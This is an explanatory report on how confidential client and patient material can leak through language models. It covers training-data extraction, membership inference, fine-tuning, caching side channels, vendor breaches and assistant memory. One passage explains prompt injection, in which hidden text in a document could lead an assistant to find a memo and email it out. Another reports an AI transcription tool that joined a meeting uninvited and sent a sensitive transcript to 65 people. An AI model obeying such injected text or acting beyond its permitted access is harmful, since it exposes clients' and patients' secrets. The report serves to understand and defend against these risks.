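Larger models memorise more. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested *The Great Gatsby* on three sizes of Llama 2, allowing up to five edits, and counted 240 extractable passages at 7 billion weights, 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion. The number of extractable passages grew eighteenfold with a tenfold increase in size. The novel is famous and widely copied, so the trend is a better guide to client files than the totals.

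A model cannot predict a random number from general knowledge, so it can lower its penalty on one only by memorising it. But a random number is harder to reproduce than an ordinary sentence, because the model has to get every digit right without help from context. Carlini and colleagues showed that models can memorise rare and even unique strings, though this does not mean they memorise most of them.

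When a model sees a text during training also matters, but the evidence on timing seems to conflict. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a canary planted very late in training and repeated only a few times could leave a stronger trace than one planted earlier and repeated far more often. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorisation in Pythia-1B, a small research model, happened early in training.

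Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models on artificial secrets, while the Pythia results concern the original training on a huge text collection, where some passages recur, which refreshes the model's memory of them. The effect of seeing text late in training is probably more relevant to professionals, since a firm that fine-tunes a model adds its own documents at the end.

The type of model can also make a large difference. Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in varying order. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each type, both with 1.1 billion weights, on the same data, then trained both for one pass on the Enron emails. For each of 3,000 different email addresses, they prompted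 both models with the 100 tokens that came before it. They then calculated how many addresses each model had at least a 50% chance of producing in 10,000 tries. The count was 213 for the left-to-right model and 16 for the diffusion model. For phone numbers, the counts were 5 and 0.

The diffusion model produced its 16 addresses when it filled in one token per step. When it filled in all the blanks at once, it produced none. A larger diffusion model with 8 billion weights produced 179 addresses, so the diffusion design does not guarantee against leaks. The test may also favour diffusion models, because it gives a model the beginning of a text and asks for the rest, which is the task that left-to-right training prepares a model for.

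### From snippets to whole books

Researchers have extracted steadily longer texts from steadily larger models. According to Luo and colleagues, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered hundreds of exact training sequences in 2021, some rare and sensitive, using only the model's outputs. A 2023 follow-up by Carlini's group measured how extraction grows with model size and repetition.

Also in 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues carried out the first large-scale extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT. They did not know what OpenAI had trained it on, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that matched text in a large collection likely to have been in the training data. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters.

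These were still fragments, and most training text did not come out. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. That range is too wide to show whether a given document is at risk. Averages also hide how unevenly models memorise, as the work on books shows.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. Their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

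| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest near-exact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by safety. The main extraction runs for this book cost from $1.37 for GPT-4.1 to about $120 for Claude. The researchers also extracted more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude.

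Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that an earlier study found another model had memorised heavily. The procedure recovered nothing from the novel *The Duchess War* with any of the four models. It also recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after the companies had finished collecting the models' training data, as one would expect if the procedure was finding memorised text.

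The researchers told the companies about the procedure in September 2025 and published after 90 days, when it still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now old, and the results do not show how their successors would perform.

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". The book results undermine that reassurance. Whether a model's weights are legally a copy is a separate question, but for a few texts the practical difference between the weights and a stored copy had become small. These results may not carry over to a client's memo, which, unlike *Harry Potter*, has not been copied and quoted all over the internet.

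### Why a match needs a control

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (July 2026) argued in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that reproducing training text does not prove memorisation on its own. Researchers also need to know how often the same procedure reproduces comparable text that the model was not trained on. As a deliberately trivial test, the team gave a chat version of OLMo 2 32B a passage and told it to repeat the passage word for word. The model succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from outside it, so its success with the training passages was not evidence of memorisation.

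The same error is harder to spot when the matches are short. The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens, the model produced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. It did the same for 1.84% of the unseen passages, which is the false-positive rate. A study without the unseen passages would have attributed all 7.54% to memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the rate fell to 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for unseen ones, and the 0.04% came from one passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

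They turned the comparison into a formal test. The software scores each unseen passage by the probability the model gives it, and a training passage counts as memorised only if its score is higher than nearly all of theirs. The number of unseen passages limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 of them, the lowest false-positive rate the test can establish is 1 in 5,001, or 0.02%.

One test of whether a model has memorised a book compares the book with a newer one by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff. After quotations from older works are removed, the highest-scoring 50-token passage in the newer book sets the threshold for counting text as memorised. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but essentially none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

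The threshold was very low, between 10^−27 and 10^−21 depending on the book, because new prose is hard to predict word for word. A passage can exceed it and still be practically impossible to extract. With q = 10^−21, a 95% chance of seeing the passage requires about 3 × 10^21 tries, which at a thousand tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to be reproduced exactly within 100,000 tries. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it is more probable than the control and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of tries.

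This argument weakens several earlier claims. The paper names four studies, published between 2023 and 2026, that counted short matches without a proper control. The best known, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), reported that fine-tuned versions of three commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books. It counted every run of five or more words that matched the book, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, and Cooper objects that a capable model could rebuild many short phrases from the names and events in a summary. Cooper also points to *The Handmaid's Tale*, for which one model scored 19.4% although its longest exact run in a single answer was 18 words.

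Liu and colleagues now publish a breakdown by run length that supports both sides. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words they counted were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Yet runs of at least 50 words, which are too long to occur by chance, covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, and the longest run in the study exceeded 460 words.

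The paper's two controls compare the test books with unrelated books and with text generated for them. These give a baseline for coincidental matches but do not show how much a model could rebuild from a summary of the right book. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how much of an excerpt its summary gave away and the length of the longest match. This is good evidence about long passages but weak evidence about five-word ones. The 85–90% figure is therefore unreliable, although the models clearly had memorised large parts of some books.

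Another unreliable method, from 2024, treats a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it. When Cooper and colleagues slightly loosened the method's rule for success, it counted a basketball player's 2026 remark as memorised by Llama 2 13B, which was trained years earlier.

They also reject the opposite conclusion of two 2025 papers, that extraction is poor evidence because models can complete text they were not trained on. Those papers had not removed near-copies of the training data from the text they treated as unseen, and in any case the false-positive rate for 50-token passages was close to zero.

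The long book extractions hold up well because each counted passage was at least 100 words. But the book study used only one control book, and A. Feder Cooper co-wrote that study, the near-verbatim study and both critiques. More evidence of this kind from people who did not help set the standard would be useful.

The Enron results are more vulnerable to the criticism. Many Enron addresses consist of a person's name and the company's domain, so a model given the name in the prompt could guess some of the 213 without having memorised them. Luo and colleagues compared Enron text with unseen emails from another source and found that their diffusion models favoured the Enron text. But they tested general passages rather than addresses, so the comparison cannot show how many of the 213 were guesses.

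A settlement figure or a date of birth is also only a few tokens long, far below the 50-token minimum. Exposure is better suited to such secrets because it has a built-in control: it compares the planted number with all the numbers that nobody planted. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could hold back some memos of the same kind and by the same lawyers, then check whether the model completes the memos it trained on better than the ones held back.

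## How likely is a model to repeat one client's document?

Most of the text researchers have extracted from language models was public and widely copied, while a settlement memo or a doctor's note may exist in a single copy. Models rarely reproduce a passage that occurs only once in a large general training set, but models fine-tuned on a hospital's or firm's records can leak far more.

A model trained on the memo might repeat its wording, including the line about $400,000. But it can also harm a client without repeating anything. An outsider may be able to tell whether a text was in the training data by comparing the probability the model gives it with the probability it gives similar texts. Researchers call this membership inference. If an addiction clinic trains a model on its records, anyone who confirms that a man's record was among them learns that he was a patient there. An outsider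 may also infer a fact about someone, such as a diagnosis, from an answer that doesn't copy any sentence from the record.

Researchers often score these tests by AUC, which is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1.

### One document in a huge training set

In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted texts in general web data and trained models on it. They chose at random which texts to plant 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and which to leave out for comparison. The texts included invented biographies, chats, and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained their largest model, which had 8 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens.

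With one copy of a biography in the training data, the best membership test had an AUC of 0.57, little better than chance. The AUC rose to 0.69 with four copies, 0.90 with sixteen and 1.0 with 64.

Hubble's models memorised a text less when the same number of copies appeared in a larger training set. Commercial training sets are much larger than Hubble's. Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many. But commercial models also tend to have more weights, and Hubble's 8-billion-weight model memorised more than its 1-billion-weight model from the same data. The experiment was too small to show which effect would be stronger at commercial scale.

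The point in training at which a document appears also matters. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer retained them. When they planted them only in the last quarter, the model retained them better than texts spread throughout. A provider might use customers' chats near the end, in the post-training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether coming late also makes post-training data easier to extract. Post-training sets are usually much smaller than the original training set, so a memo used there would make up a larger share of the data.

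Counting copies of a document can also understate how often a model trains on the fact inside it. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of the same biographies and could still recover personal details from those models. At high repetition, when the attacker knew only the person's name, recovery worked better on the larger of these models than on one trained on exact copies. The $400,000 figure might appear in different words in the memo, an email to the client and a note of a phone call. If the lawyer pastes all three into a chatbot, the model may train on the figure three times.

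### Why fine-tuning changes the odds

A 500-token memo would be one part in 30 billion of a training set the size of Llama 3's. If a firm fine-tunes a model on 10 million tokens of its own files, the memo is one part in 20,000. Fine-tuning also usually goes through the files several times and comes last, so there is little later training to overwrite the memo.

In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, on hospital records and tried to recover patients' names together with their conditions. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these simple probes recovered nothing meaningful. Later studies of larger models that write text had worse results for patients' privacy.

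Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on about 3,000 short passages, mostly a sentence or so, from published medical case reports and research papers. After three passes over this text, a membership test had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.83, depending on which weights the fine-tuning adjusted. That is well above Hubble's 0.57 for a single copy. Some of the gap may come from the test, which compared the fine-tuned model with the original. An attacker would need the probabilities from both models to run it.

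In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 8-billion-weight models to help with diagnosis, using 10,000 real inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They then gave each model the beginning of a record and checked whether its output matched the record for at least 30 tokens (about 22 words) in a row.

| Llama 3 8B | Given 50 tokens | Given 500 tokens |
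|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 2.3% | 28.2% |

The untuned model's 7.2% presumably reflects standard phrasing and text copied from the prompt, so fine-tuning added about 21 percentage points. When the researchers required a 50-token match, the fine-tuned model's rates fell to 0.2% and 5.5%.

The fine-tuned model also reproduced 3,192 identifiers in 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of these are less alarming, because a name may be the doctor's and a model can guess an age. The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped with the records and found 98 sensitive details that the standard list of identifiers does not cover, such as substance use and family relationships.

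Stopping the training early would have helped only partly. In the other model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A hospital that chose the most accurate version would therefore have had one that had memorised more than earlier versions.

Choosing a smaller model may not reduce the risk either. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that smaller models were more prone to memorise the programs used to fine-tune them, although in general training larger models usually memorise more.

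### What a spouse could find out

People who want a patient's secrets rarely have the first 500 tokens of the medical record, so Ronaghi and colleagues tested what someone could learn from more ordinary knowledge. They took Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, and trained it for three passes on 378,035 notes from 192 small family practices in the United States, with the patients' names left in. They then gave the model some facts about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and used another model to judge whether the note disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

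They ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. The last column of the table shows how much higher the AUC was for patients in the training data, averaged over all six diagnoses.

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Depression | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
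| The same, with the name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, with the name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

The facts in the bottom row are what an appointment reminder might contain. When the prompt contained these facts, 95.9% of the model's notes included at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real records. Those notes drew on an average of 2.8 different records, although the prompt described only one visit.

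About 36% of the tokens the model copied were harmless template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. But doctors copy text from one note into the next, which gives the model more chances to memorise it. Of the passages the model copied that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

The researchers chose conditions that favour leakage. They used only patients with at least one of the sensitive diagnoses and tested the model before any chat training that might have made it less likely to continue a patient's note. Each patient had 14 notes on average, so the experiment measures the risk to a whole file better than the risk to a single document.

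The test groups also had about equal numbers of patients with and without each diagnosis. Whenever the model's note disclosed HIV from the appointment details, it was right. But only about 1% of the patients in the training data had HIV, so a positive answer about an arbitrary patient deserves less trust.

Suppose the family doctor's practice trained a model in this way, and the patient's wife, who is seeking custody of their children, got access to it. She would probably know everything in the bottom row. Depression was among the hardest diagnoses to recover, so she might learn little from the model about the antidepressant. The researchers did not test for alcohol problems.

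### Legal files and redacted documents

There is less evidence on legal text. *Fragments to Facts* (2025) reports attacks on models fine-tuned to summarise legal cases. The attacks were meant to detect whether a sensitive detail, often a crime, was in the training text. Their AUC never exceeded 0.61, and they worked less well than on medical text. The paper's explanation is that legal terms are common in general training data, which makes it harder to see what fine-tuning added.

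In many cases, the attacks still flagged real details about twice as often as false ones. If that held for settlement figures, and the employer's lawyer already thought there was a 10% chance that the woman would accept $400,000, an attack that flagged that figure would raise the chance to 18%. That would be useful in a negotiation, but it is far from disclosing the memo.

An opponent who holds a redacted document may be able to do better. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 Enron emails and then blacked out details in the same emails. They mainly studied diffusion models, which can use the text on both sides of a gap to fill it. One, LLaDA-8B, restored 40.5% of email addresses and 28.9% of phone numbers exactly. Before fine-tuning, it restored only 1.4% and 0.3%, so guessing explains very little of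 the result.

This also qualifies Luo and colleagues' finding that diffusion models leak fewer email addresses than left-to-right models, because their test supplied only the text before each address. In a similar test, Wang and Asokan extracted 16.3% of the addresses from the diffusion model LLaDA and 35.9% from the left-to-right model Llama 2.

With an extra step, a left-to-right model can also use the text after a gap. In 2023 Nils Lukas and colleagues sampled several candidates for a missing detail, put each one into the passage and kept the one that made the whole passage most probable. Their test material included judgments on European human-rights cases. When Wang and Asokan applied the same method with 16 candidates, Llama 2's score on email addresses rose by 14 percentage points, to about 50%.

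Lawyers routinely give redacted documents to their opponents. The woman's lawyer might produce an email chain with the settlement figure blacked out, after the lawyer's firm had fine-tuned a model on the original. The employer's lawyer would need access to that model to look for the figure, but he would have only a few dozen candidates to compare because it is probably a round number.

Letters to the other side could also expose client material. Wang and Asokan also trained two diffusion models on 10,000 pairs of prompts and answers from a public collection. Given only an answer, the models reproduced the exact prompt 3.36% and 1.78% of the time. If a chatbot drafted the lawyer's settlement letter from the memo, and a diffusion model later trained on that conversation, her opponent could enter the letter and try to recover the memo. The prompts in the test were at most 100 tokens long, so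 a full memo would presumably be much harder to recover, and most language models are not diffusion models.

### Recall or a good guess?

A model can reveal a diagnosis without having memorised anything about the patient. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on hospital records made up of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. When they gave it only a patient's age, it never predicted a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of its attempts. When they gave it the first 50 codes of a record, it exceeded 30% for 202 patients in the mental-health category and was correct for 72% of them.

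Some such predictions require only general medical knowledge. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, which is a reasonable inference. In another case it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls. The researchers thought the record lacked relevant cues and flagged this case for further checks, although a doctor might well suspect drinking after repeated falls.

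Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the model again to test whether its prediction came from one patient's data or a general pattern. If the prediction disappears after a small change, the model may have memorised that patient's data. If it persists for people of similar ages, it more likely reflects a general pattern. A membership test on the same model found no significant difference between patients in the training data and other patients.

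If an insurer uses a model to guess correctly that a patient has a drinking problem, the patient may be harmed whether or not the guess depended on the patient's record. The difference matters for the doctor's duty of confidentiality, because if the model would have made the same guess without the record, the doctor's disclosure did not cause the harm.

### Leaks outside the laboratory

The researchers who extracted training text from ChatGPT and other commercial products were looking for published text, while the patient records came from models that researchers had trained themselves. These experiments therefore do not show whether a commercial model has ever reproduced a client's file from its training data.

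Such a leak would also be hard to prove. Suppose a stranger asks a chatbot about employment disputes and the answer includes the woman's name and the $400,000 figure. Someone would have to show that the provider had trained on the memo, and that the chatbot had not guessed the figure or taken it from a web search, an uploaded file or another user's session. The provider has most of that evidence. The stranger would probably assume that the chatbot had made the details up, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that leaks do not happen.

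The chance that a stranger would come across the memo by accident can be estimated only roughly. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* reports how often models responded to ordinary sentences with at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The rate was 0.4–0.9% for everyday sentences and 1.4–2.8% for sentences resembling the training data, compared with 9.0–13.6% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. Much of the longest copied text was boilerplate, such as licence notices.

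A model can also output unique text by accident. Of the outputs Comma generated without a prompt, 6.6% contained a run of at least 50 tokens that occurred only once in the training data. Some of these runs may be common templates with one unusual name or number, but that name or number may be the confidential part of a client's letter.

### Two readings of the settlement memo

On one reading of this evidence, the lawyer who pasted her memo into a consumer chatbot faces little risk from training. The provider may never select the chat. If it does, the memo would be a single copy in a large training set and would have little effect on the model. The employer's lawyer would also struggle to write a prompt that produces the figure, or to recognise it.

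The other reading is that nobody outside the provider has measured the risk. Outsiders can study Comma, OLMo 3 and Hubble because their training data are public, but they cannot search a commercial provider's training data or see which chats went into it. Cooper and colleagues point out that failing to extract a text is no evidence that the model did not train on it, so outsiders cannot use a failed attack to show that a chat was left out. A few documents could also be at much higher risk than the averages suggest, such as a memo that the lawyer pasted into a dozen conversations.

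The first reading is more convincing for a memo pasted once, because extraction would be likely only if the results differed greatly from those on open models. But the second reading is correct that no outsider can quantify the risk for a particular product. The provider could quantify it by planting canaries among the chats it trains on and publishing how well outsiders could recover them.

Neither reading should much reassure a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own files. Researchers have measured the risk from fine-tuning, at least for medical records, and it can be high. The firm does have an advantage over the lawyer with the chatbot, because it holds the documents, the fine-tuned model and often the original model, so it can test whether training made the $400,000 figure more probable.

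## How can client material reach someone else without any training?

When a lawyer gives a chatbot a settlement memo, the memo passes through software that stores, searches and displays text. A fault in that software can show the memo word for word to a stranger, even if nobody ever trains a model on it.

### Faults that mix up users

In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, a free software library that its servers used to fetch user information from temporary storage. The servers reused a pool of open connections to this storage. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually this caused an error. But if the leftover reply was of the expected type, ChatGPT treated it as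 valid, even when it contained another user's data.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, a fault in a software library may have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's chat history, and a lawyer's first message could contain an entire memo. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the library with its maintainers, and added a check that stored data belong to the user who requests them. It believed that very few people's data had reached anyone else.

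The 2023 fault exposed material to random recipients, so the employer's lawyer would have been very unlikely to receive the memo. Some newer flaws would have let an attacker choose the victim. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported one in September 2026. The security firm Parameter Labs found another in October (InternetUA, *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання*, 2026). Through the second flaw, an attacker could hide program code in a public ChatGPT conversation and send someone the link. If the victim opened it while logged in, the code could copy all of their private chats to an outside server.

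The researchers reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI rated it critical and had fixed it by 26 October. The researchers had tested it only on their own accounts, so their tests harmed no ordinary users, but someone else could have found the flaw first.

### What response times reveal

A reply usually comes faster when the prompt begins the same way as one the provider has already processed and cached. If all customers share one cache, anyone can send a text, time the reply and work out whether another customer recently sent a prompt that began the same way.

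Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for such sharing at 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers timed 250 of these prompts and 250 entirely new ones. Two random prompts have less than a 1 in 10^25 chance of sharing even their first 15 letters, so consistently faster replies meant the provider was reusing the victim's prompt. The researchers counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

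The researchers detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache among all customers. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, but only for a model that converts text into the lists of numbers used in retrieval. A firm might run such a model over its entire document store. The researchers had to send the victim's prompt 25 times to detect the sharing at these two companies, so a memo sent once would have been harder to spot. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested shared caches only within each customer organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

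The researchers told the companies in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations, and OpenAI fixed its retrieval model.

Timing replies is a poor way to read someone else's memo, because it can only confirm a guess that matches from the first word. Gu and colleagues considered recovering unknown prompts one token at a time but could not make it work, because they could not reliably detect a single extra matching token and one wrong token ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement is also difficult, because each guess puts the attacker's own text into the cache. They thought a known template with blanks for personal details might be easier to attack. A clinic's standard referral letter is one such template, though the timing signal weakened for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens.

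A provider's separation of its customers can also fail if another company sits between the provider and the user. The gateway OpenRouter forwards many customers' requests to model providers under its own account, so each provider sees a single customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. Customers who connected directly had separate caches. Through OpenRouter, one customer's prompts matched another's cached text in every case for which Groq reported a figure, and reply times gave strong evidence that customers shared a cache at Fireworks.

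At OpenAI the rate was 4.8%, well below Fahey's 50% threshold for detection, but random prompts should not match at all. The sharing stopped when customers used their own provider accounts through OpenRouter. Fahey reported the sharing to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey gave it access.

Fahey also writes that Gu and colleagues had shown how to reconstruct prompts token by token, which overstates their result. But the warning about gateways is sound. Legal software that serves many firms through one provider account has the same structure as OpenRouter, so a firm using it cannot rely solely on the provider's separation of customers.

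### Open links and open storage

ChatGPT users can create a link that lets other people read a conversation. In 2025 OpenAI tested a setting that also made shared conversations visible to search engines. Users had to switch it on, and a notice warned them that the chats might appear in search results. Even so, Google indexed more than 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal, according to Fortune (2025).

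OpenAI had withdrawn the setting by 5 August, as Morris reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (2025). Search Engine Land adds that the company was working to get the chats removed from search results, although removal would not recover copies people had already saved. Later that month, Fortune found conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok on Google too.

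A lawyer might create such a link just to show a colleague the negotiating plan. The insurer in *Harleysville* kept its privilege after a similar mistake, but a lawyer who had switched on a setting despite a warning about search engines would probably find it harder to show that the precautions were reasonable.

The company that stores the chats can also leave them open to outsiders. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files in online storage. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the files included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, though nobody had confirmed malicious access. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, reports that they also included business documents.

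*How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025) describes how a security researcher gained access to a law firm's files through a fault at Filevine, a legal software company. The researcher read the code of a Filevine web page that never finished loading and found the address of a server behind it. A request to that server, with any project name and no login, returned a digital key that gave full administrator access to the firm's files on Box. The researcher searched for "confidential", got nearly 100,000 results and stopped there.

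The researcher reported the fault on 27 October 2025, and Filevine confirmed on 21 November that it had been fixed. After talking to the company, the researcher added that the fault affected only one law firm and was in a "non-production instance", meaning a system outside Filevine's live service. That limits the scale, but by the researcher's account the key still opened the firm's real files. The fault had nothing to do with a language model. It could have occurred in any software that connects to a firm's document store, and AI tools give firms a reason to make more such connections.

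An ordinary intrusion at another legal supplier affected far more people. DocketWise makes software for immigration lawyers, whose files include asylum applications and passport data. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When Your Legal Tech Vendor Gets Breached*, an intruder had been inside DocketWise's data transfer system since September 2025. The breach exposed the personal information of 116,666 people, and the company disclosed it in April 2026.

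### Leaks inside a firm

Some secrets must be kept from other lawyers in the same firm. Suppose the firm representing the woman hires a lawyer who used to advise her former employer. The firm promises to keep him away from her case, an arrangement called an information barrier. Without AI, the barrier can still work despite some carelessness with file permissions, because he would have to know the memo existed and look for it.

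An assistant that searches every file removes that obstacle. The new lawyer asks it what plaintiffs in dismissal cases usually accept. It finds the woman's memo because the memo is close in meaning to the question, and its answer mentions $400,000. He has got round the barrier without trying to, and he may not realise it if the answer does not name its source.

Client material can reach someone else if the software searches through an account that can open everything and never checks who is asking. The same can happen if the software does check, but against outdated permissions. Even correct permissions on a memo may not protect its contents if a lawyer on the case has saved the assistant's summary of it in a shared folder.

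An outdated permission caused a similar breach at an Ontario hospital, although there the material went to the people on a meeting's invitation list rather than across a barrier between cases. DWW explains that a doctor had joined online meetings from a personal email address, against hospital policy. When the doctor left in 2023, the hospital did not remove that address from a recurring invitation. The following year, the doctor installed Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool, and gave it access to a calendar that still received the invitations.

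On 23 September 2024 the tool joined a meeting of liver specialists that the doctor did not attend. It then emailed all 65 people on the invitation a summary and a link to the full transcript, according to Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. The documents contained sensitive health information about seven patients. The hospital cancelled the invitation. It reported the breach to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario that December, according to the commissioner's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

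Organisations can also label documents to stop AI tools from processing them. In January 2026, Microsoft found that Copilot Chat, the assistant in its office software, was summarising emails marked confidential. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that a code fault made Copilot ignore the labels on messages in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft has since changed the configuration for customers worldwide.

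Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they were not already authorised to see. That is plausible, because the users had written the emails themselves. The company also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which is harder to accept. According to a Microsoft notice quoted in McMahon's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*, Copilot had summarised labelled emails even where the customer had set up a policy to prevent unauthorised sharing.

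The notice also appeared on a support site for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England. The NHS told the BBC that the fault had not exposed patient information. A lawyer could still have pasted one of these summaries, now without its label, into a document for other people. The fault also casts some doubt on a tribunal's remark that Copilot avoids the confidentiality risks of public chatbots.

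### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model does not always distinguish its instructions from the documents in the same prompt. An attack called prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in a document, for example in print too pale for a person to notice. If a lawyer asks an assistant to summarise the document, the assistant may also follow the hidden instructions.

The damage that hidden text in a document can do depends on what the assistant can reach. An assistant that can see only that document has little else to reveal. If it can also search the firm's files and send email, the hidden text might get it to find the settlement memo and send it out. Litigation makes it unusually easy to plant such a document, because each side has to read what the other produces. An opposing lawyer who tried this would risk their career, but might also pass on a client's document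 without knowing that it contained hidden text.

The evidence for this route comes largely from security research. ITPro mentions that academic researchers found weaknesses in Copilot's retrieval system in 2024 that could lead to breaches of confidentiality, but does not report that anyone used them to steal a client's file.

### What an assistant remembers

Many assistants save notes about their users, which works well for people who use them for their own affairs. A lawyer, however, may use one assistant for dozens of clients, and it may save "would settle for $400,000" without recording whose position that was. When the lawyer asks for an opening offer in another dismissal case, the note could influence the figure or even appear in a letter to the second client.

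In 2025 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues introduced CIMemories to test a related problem, in which a model brings details from one part of a person's life into another. The test uses invented users, each with about 100 or more saved details about matters such as health, money and legal affairs. A model receives the details along with a task, such as applying for a bank loan, and the researchers check whether its answer includes anything inappropriate to the task, such as medical history.

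*Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses this test to measure how harmless fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging which memories to share. A firm that fine-tunes an assistant on its own letters could therefore make the assistant more likely to share confidential memories, even if the letters contain no secrets.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) names CIMemories and *PersistBench* (2026) as the only two tests its authors knew of that directly target leaks between areas of a user's life. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (October 2026) introduces another test, MemJoin, for privacy risks that arise across sessions.

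CIMemories tests whether a model reveals to a bank or a landlord something that only the user should know. It doesn't show how often an assistant would confuse two clients. The lawyer is entitled to know both clients' secrets, so the assistant would have to recognise which matter each secret belongs to, and the two matters may look almost the same.

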